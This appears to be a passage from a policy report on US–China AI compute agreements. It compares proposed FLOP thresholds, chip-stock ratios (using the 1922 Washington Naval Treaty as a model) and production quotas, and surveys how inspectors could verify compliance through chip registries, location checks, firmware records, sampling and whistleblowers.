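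*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty around such a limit, and four proposals published in 2025 set numerical limits. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold in the American remote-access rule of November 2026.

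A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to allow for better algorithms. They add a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that if the threshold is too low, the world would lose a great deal of value from AI that it could have used safely.

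It is unclear how strict Al Ramiah and colleagues mean the 10²⁵ limit to be. They give it as an example of an initial ceiling, but say that a run above it would attract closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who helped write that paper, also wrote one with Barten that lists runs above that figure as banned outright.

The other two proposals set the ban at 10²⁷. They are *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, detailed in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would also limit the running speed of a trained AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s.

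| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Limits on speed or clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Groups of more than 16 H100s only in declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (possibly only closer scrutiny) | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
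| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, extra checks on clusters above 10¹⁸ |
| Daley | No ban | Number left open | – |

To see what these numbers mean in practice, divide the threshold by the speed of the cluster:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip)

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten thousand such chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and sixteen would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

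| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Scher and colleagues calculate that a forbidden run would take only two years on their 16 chips, because they assume 8-bit operations and 50 per cent use. Either way, the limit on clusters supports the limit on runs, because a group of chips small enough to stay undeclared would be too slow for a forbidden run to be practical.

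A limit on the size of training runs would be the same for both countries, but how much it restricts each depends on how large a run that country can do. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute has kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁷ by now, and most or all of those will be American. At the rate used above, the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee would reach 10²⁷ in less than a month, while Huawei's site at Horinger would need about a year. A cap at 10²⁷ would therefore restrict the United States considerably but have very little effect on China for some time, whereas a cap at 10²⁴ would restrict both immediately.

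### What counts as one run

If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer that wants a model requiring 10²⁵ FLOP to train might instead train a dozen specialised models, each just below the limit, and send every question to the most suitable one. Or it might distil a much larger model that someone else built before the agreement. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that adjusts a model's own parameters, so the computation used to produce the larger model's answers would apparently not count towards the limit.

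Aguirre's accounting rules are meant to close gaps like this. They count every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation, and stop only where a human has significantly changed the material. A fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to train the original, and a distilled model's total includes that of its teacher. The total for a Chinese model distilled from an American one would therefore include the American model's whole training run. However, the Chinese developer may not know how large that run was, and may deny having used the American model at all. The rules also leave a gap, because failed trials do not count if a human chose to discard them.

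Developers could also split up illegal runs. A hundred offices with 15 H100s each would hold 1,500 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 days if they could work together without losing speed. Scher and colleagues would treat such a network as a single cluster, and their definition also limits its memory and the speed of its connections. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained a large model across separate sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Sites that exchange less data are harder to tell from unrelated offices.

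### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Even if everyone obeys a fixed limit on FLOP, it permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, a legal run can produce a model that used to take 2 × 10²⁴. To keep capabilities where they were, the parties would have to cut the limit to 5 × 10²³. Sixteen H100s could reach that in two and a half years, whereas the original limit would take them five. After *n* such doublings of efficiency, the parties would have to divide the original limit by 2ⁿ.

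Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, a run within a limit of 10²⁴ could match one that had once required 9 × 10²⁴. After a little more than four years, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 100, and 16 chips could match the original forbidden run in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer design that underlies today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

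One remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower it whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computation. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could withhold approval if its developers were benefiting from the old limit. Each reduction also extends the rule to smaller clusters, which are hard to find.

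The other remedy is to restrict the research itself, which Scher and colleagues propose with evident reluctance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) explains why limits on chips would not be enough. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the 2025 draft would let anyone own twice that much without declaring it. However, several of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs, so a cap on runs would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat.

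AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes limits that depend less on counting operations. Governments could restrict how much a model may improve in post-training, how long AI agents may work without supervision, or how much compute a company may use to run its own models internally. They could also forbid companies to let AI systems design their successors. These rules would address the parties' fears more directly, but they would require foreign inspectors to work inside the laboratories and read code and company messages.

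### National stocks

Governments could also limit the total computing power in each country, measured in H100-equivalents or TPP. They would have to choose whether to freeze each country at its current level, set an equal cap or fix a ratio between them. Epoch AI's breakdown of computing power by location implies that the United States had roughly 14.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had roughly 2 million.

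A freeze at those levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China. The United States would scrap nothing, and its developers could run more experiments, train more models at once and serve more customers than China's. China would give up hope of catching up. Its position might get worse, because chips wear out and China could not replace its Nvidia chips unless Washington let it buy new ones.

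Beijing might nevertheless do better under a freeze than without any agreement. Nvidia's output is so much larger than Huawei's that the United States would give up far more growth. A freeze favours the leader if its rival would otherwise catch up, but not if the gap would otherwise widen. Chinese officials who trust forecasts of rapid growth at Huawei and CXMT will expect China to catch up without a freeze, while those who doubt the forecasts may expect it to fall further behind.

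An equal cap would shift the burden to the United States. If each country were allowed 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to shut down about two-thirds of its stock, while China could more than double its own. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this unless it comes to see large stocks of compute as dangerous in themselves.

The obvious compromise is a ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips. If the ratio were five to three in America's favor and the American stock stayed at its present level, China could have 8.7 million H100-equivalents. Chinese factories, making a million a year, would need almost seven years to raise China's stock to that ceiling. Unless the United States sold China chips to make up the difference, the higher ceiling would be of little use to China for most of a decade.

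The parties would also have to decide whose total a chip counts toward. If the agreement counted chips by location, China could add computing power by renting chips abroad, as its companies already do in Malaysia. If it counted them by user, every cloud company would have to report its customers.

A country could keep to a cap on stocks and still do much more with its chips. It could improve memory and connections, which neither unit measures, and keep more of its chips working at once. If only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, as ChinaTalk assumed, raising that to 40 per cent would double the computation without adding any chips.

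### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known agreement built on ratios is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed to end a race to build battleships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which put American, British and Japanese tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3.

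The ratio came out of a freeze proposed by Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state. He wanted everyone to stop building and to base the limits on existing strength, including ships under construction. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because this promise would make it harder for its rivals to fight near Japan. China might likewise accept less compute than the United States if it got something else it wanted, such as a binding promise on export controls.

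The Washington Naval Treaty limited how many capital ships each navy could have, and for most of a decade it stopped the race to build them. Scher and colleagues point out that it listed the ships to be scrapped by name, and that the parties exchanged inventories and notified each other when they replaced a ship. It also defined in detail how to measure a ship's tonnage, leaving out fuel so that navies with long distances to cover would not be at a disadvantage. An agreement on chips would need equally careful definitions, for example of which operations count towards a chip's speed.

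The Washington Naval Treaty restricted other warships much less than battleships. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked, and the signatories soon began building cruisers up to the limit. There was no limit on the number of destroyers or submarines until a further treaty in 1930. The American and Japanese navies could also turn some of the large hulls they would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war. The treaty also did not ensure that Japan would remain content with third place in the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

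The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects to this whole approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon, and that states compete over inputs such as compute, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was not designed to count. The proposals above do try to count one of these inputs, chips, which are easier to count than talent. The objection is stronger when it comes to what a country would give up, because shutting down a data centre also means losing the banking software, medical research and office work that ran on it, while a country that scrapped a battleship lost only naval power.

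### Chip production

An agreement could limit how many AI chips factories produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmaking countries divide a global production ceiling among themselves, much as OPEC members do with oil, with each government licensing its own manufacturers. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China jointly limit annual production to what the world needs to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Production would stop at any factory where inspectors could not track the output.

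Countries outside the bargain would bear much of the cost. Taiwan and South Korea would lose sales, yet neither would have a seat on the executive council at first. Taiwan also could not easily sign, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that already covers its nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

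China's main loss would be the prospect of self-sufficiency in AI chips. If each country had to keep its output at 2026 levels, Huawei would remain a very small producer next to Nvidia. Beijing would probably resist such a limit more than a cap on training, since it would lose an industry it has spent years building and would still depend on foreign suppliers.

Manufacturers could respond to a quota on chip numbers by making each chip more powerful, or by selling gaming chips that also run AI well. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI chips. Even a complete stop to chip production would leave the existing chips in place. The 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP every day and a half.

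Controls further up the supply chain would take effect more slowly but might be easier to apply. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a $400 million lithography machine is much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues think it might be a decade or more if the parties dismantled existing chips and chip factories. They decided against this option because people could then no longer use the AI models they already have.

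### A halt to frontier training

A cap on the size of training runs becomes a halt once it is below what the leading developers need to train a better model. The 10²⁴ limit would be a halt from the start. Companies could go on selling access to existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but nobody could train a stronger general model. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to make much more capable systems safe.

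They accept that the United States would be giving up its technological lead. But at first American companies would still have the better models, and Chinese companies would lose their chance to overtake them by training. Companies in both countries would have to write off much of what they had invested in larger data centres. Aguirre suggests Washington begin alone, by asking every company that operates in the United States or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. It would then press other countries to follow and could lift the pause if they refused.

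The easiest way to undermine the halt would be through existing models. Developers could give them better tools and instructions, or let them compute for longer on each problem, without further training. Developers could also use them for AI research. Scher and colleagues were willing to leave developers mostly free to run models because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once an AI system could automate a large part of AI research, the parties would have to control how developers ran models as well as how they trained them.

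By 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A ban on training would then still allow thousands of AI systems to work on better algorithms in data centres that complied with it. To prevent this, the parties would have to limit what existing models may do, and inspectors would need to examine even data centres used only to answer customers' questions.

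## Checking declared chips and what they run

A limit on training runs or national stocks is worth little to either government unless it can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed the scheme on which much of the later work builds. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.)

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions: whether an operator ran what it declared, whether that work was allowed, whether its declared chips did anything else, and whether it has chips it did not declare. A government that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to notice, so a weak check on any one question undermines the others. The first three questions concern chips that inspectors already know about, while finding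 chips that never entered the registry requires separate search methods.

### From the factory to the registry

Inspectors would begin at the factories because there are so few that matter. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, which efficient AI training requires. Shavit suggests filming the key machines continuously, as nuclear inspectors do at fuel plants, to count reliably the silicon wafers each line produces. The wafers would then go to other plants to be cut into chips and packaged. Each handover would go on record, and if a batch disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its owner, a registry would link its permanent serial number to the owner's name. The owner would have to report any later sale or breakage.

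TSMC, SMIC, the packaging plants and every later owner would have to cooperate. Governments would also need to know each chip's true speed, since a manufacturer could help its government by understating it. Scher points out that factories can learn a lot from a chip's design, and that an independent laboratory can take a finished chip apart.

The records have to be very accurate. On Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, if one in a thousand of Nvidia's new chips went missing before being registered, whoever had them would hold the equivalent of 23,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two weeks.

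Chips already in use are harder to register because nobody kept such records of where they went. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would then visit and count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, since developers are learning to train one model across many sites. They add that tracking is easier when fewer countries have large numbers of chips. Export controls therefore help, and every large sale to a new country makes an eventual agreement harder to verify.

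### Confirming where a chip is

The simplest way to check a chip's location is to send inspectors, who compare serial numbers with the registry and install cameras that show whether any chips leave the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, whereas most of the methods in their catalogue need years of development. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. But operators must let foreigners into their data centres, and governments may refuse for fear of espionage.

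A remote check can use the delay of a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose the registry lists a chip in Johor, and a server in nearby Singapore receives the reply 3 milliseconds after sending the number. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign the number, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The true limit is probably below 200 kilometres, since light is about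 a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

A late reply proves much less, because it could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a busy network. The method can therefore confirm a declared location but can seldom show that a declaration is false. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area, though every unexplained millisecond adds 150 kilometres of uncertainty. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. But in an agreement between the United States and China, most of each side's chips would stay in its own country, and the method would often miss a chip that had moved from a declared site to a secret one in the next town. One advantage of this imprecision is that a government might be willing to reveal roughly, but not exactly, where its chips are.

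The server locates the secret key, not the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer for the chip from somewhere else.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is interested in using location checks to stop smuggling. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after the indictment over Supermicro's servers.

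Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ on whether it requires tracking. According to a congressional summary relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department must introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and that companies' existing security practices may qualify.

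Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department must, within a year of enactment, require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism may be hardware, software or even a periodic inspection of the buyer's stock, and the department decides which methods to accept. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, and says inspections should be random or at very short notice.

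The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's behaviour since then supports him. It has announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits.

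Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Neither the Act nor Nvidia's software would be enough to verify a treaty. Both are meant to inform the US government about chips abroad, and China would want equivalent information about chips in the United States. Chinese officials already suspected that the H20 contained hidden tracking functions, so they are unlikely to accept software written by Nvidia as neutral.

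### Recording what a chip has run

Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know what it has been running. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, keep a record. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy those weights and compute a hash, a short string of digits derived from them. The same data always produce the same hash, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The owner stores the copied weights and the chip stores only the hash, so an inspector who reads the chip learns nothing about the model.

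The owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, including the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved during the run). When an inspector reads a hash from a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to weights with that hash. Shavit expects this to be very difficult to fake, because the weights depend so closely on the data and settings. Inspectors would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

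The owner always has the chip, and a government with unlimited access to it could probably tamper with its records. Inspectors would therefore examine the chip physically, since most ways of tampering leave damage that is hard to hide. An operator that does not want foreigners in its data centre could remove any storage holding sensitive data and then send the selected chips to a neutral site.

### How many chips to inspect

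A large training run leaves traces on many chips, so inspectors can rely on a random sample. If a fraction *q* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips took part in a violation, inspectors need to check 230 chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching the operator and 459 for a 99 per cent chance. These sample sizes are enough whether the operator owns 10,000 chips or a million, because only the share involved matters.

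Shavit derives that share from the size of the run. At its 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 116,000 days of work by one chip. If it lasts 30 days, it occupies at least 3,860 chips, or 3.86 per cent of a stock of 100,000. A few of these will have no record to find. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a probability of 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent, of recording at least one during the month. This reduces *q* to 3.67 per cent, and the sample needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection is

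n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0367) ≈ 62 chips a month

Slowing the run down hardly helps the operator, because the run then uses fewer chips at a time but each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot is incriminating only if the firmware took it after the run had passed the threshold.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how many inspectors the world would need. The table treats the stock at the end of 2025 as 20 million H100s and uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

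| Threshold | Chips in a 30-day run | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 153,000 | 150 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 386,000 | 1,500 | 2 |

A threshold of 10²⁵ would require an inspectorate similar in size to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. The limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose would require more than five times as many, though their draft relies less on sampling because it gathers chips into permanently monitored sites. Faster chips make inspection harder because a run of a given size needs fewer of them.

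These figures hold only if every chip in the sample either has an honest record or shows signs of tampering. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers solve this problem, and the inspectors' guarantee would not cover those chips.

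### Security features on the chip

Shavit's records are only as trustworthy as the firmware, or control software, that makes them. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved firmware. Confidential Computing lets two parties encrypt their data so that only a program they have both examined can use it. An American inspector could use it to learn whether a Chinese model passes a test without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions. Chips with both features could also issue signed certificates of the work they had done.

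Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip has run, but doubt that current versions would hold up against a determined government. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

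Washington would also have to trust features that Huawei designed, and Beijing would have to trust features that Nvidia designed. Each government could compare a few chips with the published designs by removing and scanning one layer at a time, which destroys the chip, but it would also need to be sure that the designs contained no hidden functions.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

An operator might submit a false transcript, so inspectors would repeat parts of the declared training in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides guard. It has no outside connection, and only the verdict on the transcript leaves the building. The operator loads the transcript, and the cluster checks that it matches hashes the operator has already handed over. Inspectors then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, the cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint,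 trains on the declared data and compares its result with the later checkpoint. The match need only be close, because small hardware variations add up even when the same machine repeats the same work.

The formula for sampling chips also applies to transcripts. If 5 per cent of the segments between checkpoints are false, rerunning 45 segments gives a 90 per cent chance of checking at least one false one. For a transcript with 1,000 segments, this takes 4.5 per cent of the original run's computation. Dividing the run into 10,000 shorter segments reduces that share to less than half a per cent, but the operator must then store 10,000 checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, the checkpoints take up at least 10,000 terabytes. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

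Random sampling is poor at finding a falsehood confined to one segment. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, rerunning 45 of them has less than half a per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues would apply tests that need less computation to every segment, such as checking that the training data came in a random order and that the model has memorised the data it was trained on most recently. Researchers have tried such tests only in limited experiments.

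Shavit would also require developers to hand over hashes of their data and settings before training starts, which makes it harder to invent a suitable training history afterwards. This works poorly when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Researchers have found ways to fool the earlier method that Shavit's scheme builds on, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

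Inspectors could check a model's answers to users in a similar way, by rerunning a sample of the prompts. Baker and colleagues believe the answers can be reproduced exactly if the operator records the model's random choices, keeps prompts in their original groups and uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences. The operator would have to store prompts, perhaps for several days, and customers with medical or classified data may object to this. Storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model.

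A cryptographic proof could in principle make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The developer would publish a proof that it had carried out the declared computation correctly, and anyone could check it without seeing the model or the data. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself, because the software has to turn each simple step of training into many operations on much larger numbers. In 2023, Shavit ruled out such methods for large training runs because of this inefficiency. Even a thousandfold overhead would turn a 29-day run on 10,000 H100s into one that takes the same chips 79 years.

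### Measuring from outside the chip

Inspectors who do not trust a chip can attach their own equipment, such as a network tap, which copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. They then compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Copying everything would be impractical, because the data passing between H100s could fill a one-terabyte disk in just over a second.

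Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the industry's fastest and most closely guarded connections to install them. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. Inspectors can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys. Even when they can read the traffic, nobody has yet found a reliable way to use it to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

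Power meters provide a different kind of evidence. They show how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors can then ask whether the declared work explains all of those hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a single training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the run would have used 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total. If the operator secretly achieved 50 per cent, the run would have used only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run.

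The share of peak performance that chips achieve is hard to determine from outside, and ranges from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best rate anyone could achieve in practice, and help honest operators reach that rate to avoid false suspicion. Some error will remain, and at a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 per cent over a month amounts to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Power meters could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but probably not one as low as 10²⁴.

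Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it but only a slow one to the outside. If it produced 100,000 words a second for users, it would send out less than a megabyte each second. To train a large model together with other groups, it would have to exchange updates about as large as the model, and sending a terabyte over a link of one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days. Even if better methods cut the data a hundredfold, each exchange would take nearly three hours. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code, though they could not learn from the limit what text the chips were producing.

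Some researchers want to monitor and control AI chips with a single device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. This secure processor sits beside an AI chip, records samples of its memory and can restrict which other chips it communicates with. The device's enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

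### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group these methods, along with several that rely on people, into six layers. In principle, each layer could answer all four of their questions by itself, so if one failed, inspectors could still rely on the others.

| Layer | Readiness in 2025 | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Basic versions common, robust ones still to be developed | May require replacing millions of chips |
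| Network taps | Analysis of the traffic unsolved | Strongest versions need redesigned connections |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | Unsolved technical problems, but could be added to existing chips | Trusted clusters and perhaps a sensor for every chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Depend on how well staff can lie |
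| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest having employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, where they can compare the company's declarations with what they know of their own work. If everyone stays for the same length of time, the company cannot tell who reported something.

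Money might encourage people to come forward. Scher cites a US programme that offers people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would offer the same share of the fines in smuggling cases. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House of Representatives.

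Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about such a project. Even so, human sources make the technical checks harder to defeat, because a government would need experts to tamper with the equipment, and any of them might talk.

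The technical layers have received very little money. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms after an announcement in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and having the best available experts attack them before starting mass production.

If governments reached an agreement before this work was finished, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten add that when inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, the operator can switch it off, and inspectors can verify that it stays off. This would be reliable and need very little new technology, but the operator would lose all the legitimate work the chip could have done.

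## Finding chips that were not declared

Even if American inspectors confirmed that every chip China declared had run exactly what its owner reported, they would not know whether China had left others off the list. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq. Throughout the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found no serious problem. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The agency discovered the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War.

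*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) therefore treats the search for secret facilities as separate from routine checks on declared ones. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, which the agency introduced after Iraq, states also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as buildings beside nuclear plants, and let inspectors in. Chips are harder to search for than enriched uranium, which leaves particles that a laboratory can identify from a cloth wiped over a surface. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips have no notable physical properties and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

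### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any agreement built on a compute threshold must keep monitored chips within the rules, bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that are unmonitored. Governments would bring most existing chips under monitoring by declaring them when they join. If inspectors then tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start, since a hidden stock could no longer grow.

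They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Suppose better algorithms cut that number from 100,000 to 1,000. A hidden data centre could then be smaller and look more like an ordinary building, and searchers would have many more buildings of that size to rule out. Inspectors inside declared data centres could still check each chip individually, although they would have more owners to watch. Tracking chips from the factory would also work much the same way. A secret chip factory might eventually become practical, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

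Inspectors who have doubts about a chip or a factory can have it switched off, but only if they know it exists. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus on chips that are already monitored. The two researchers don't conclude that most research money should go into finding undeclared chips, because progress there may be harder.

### Satellite images

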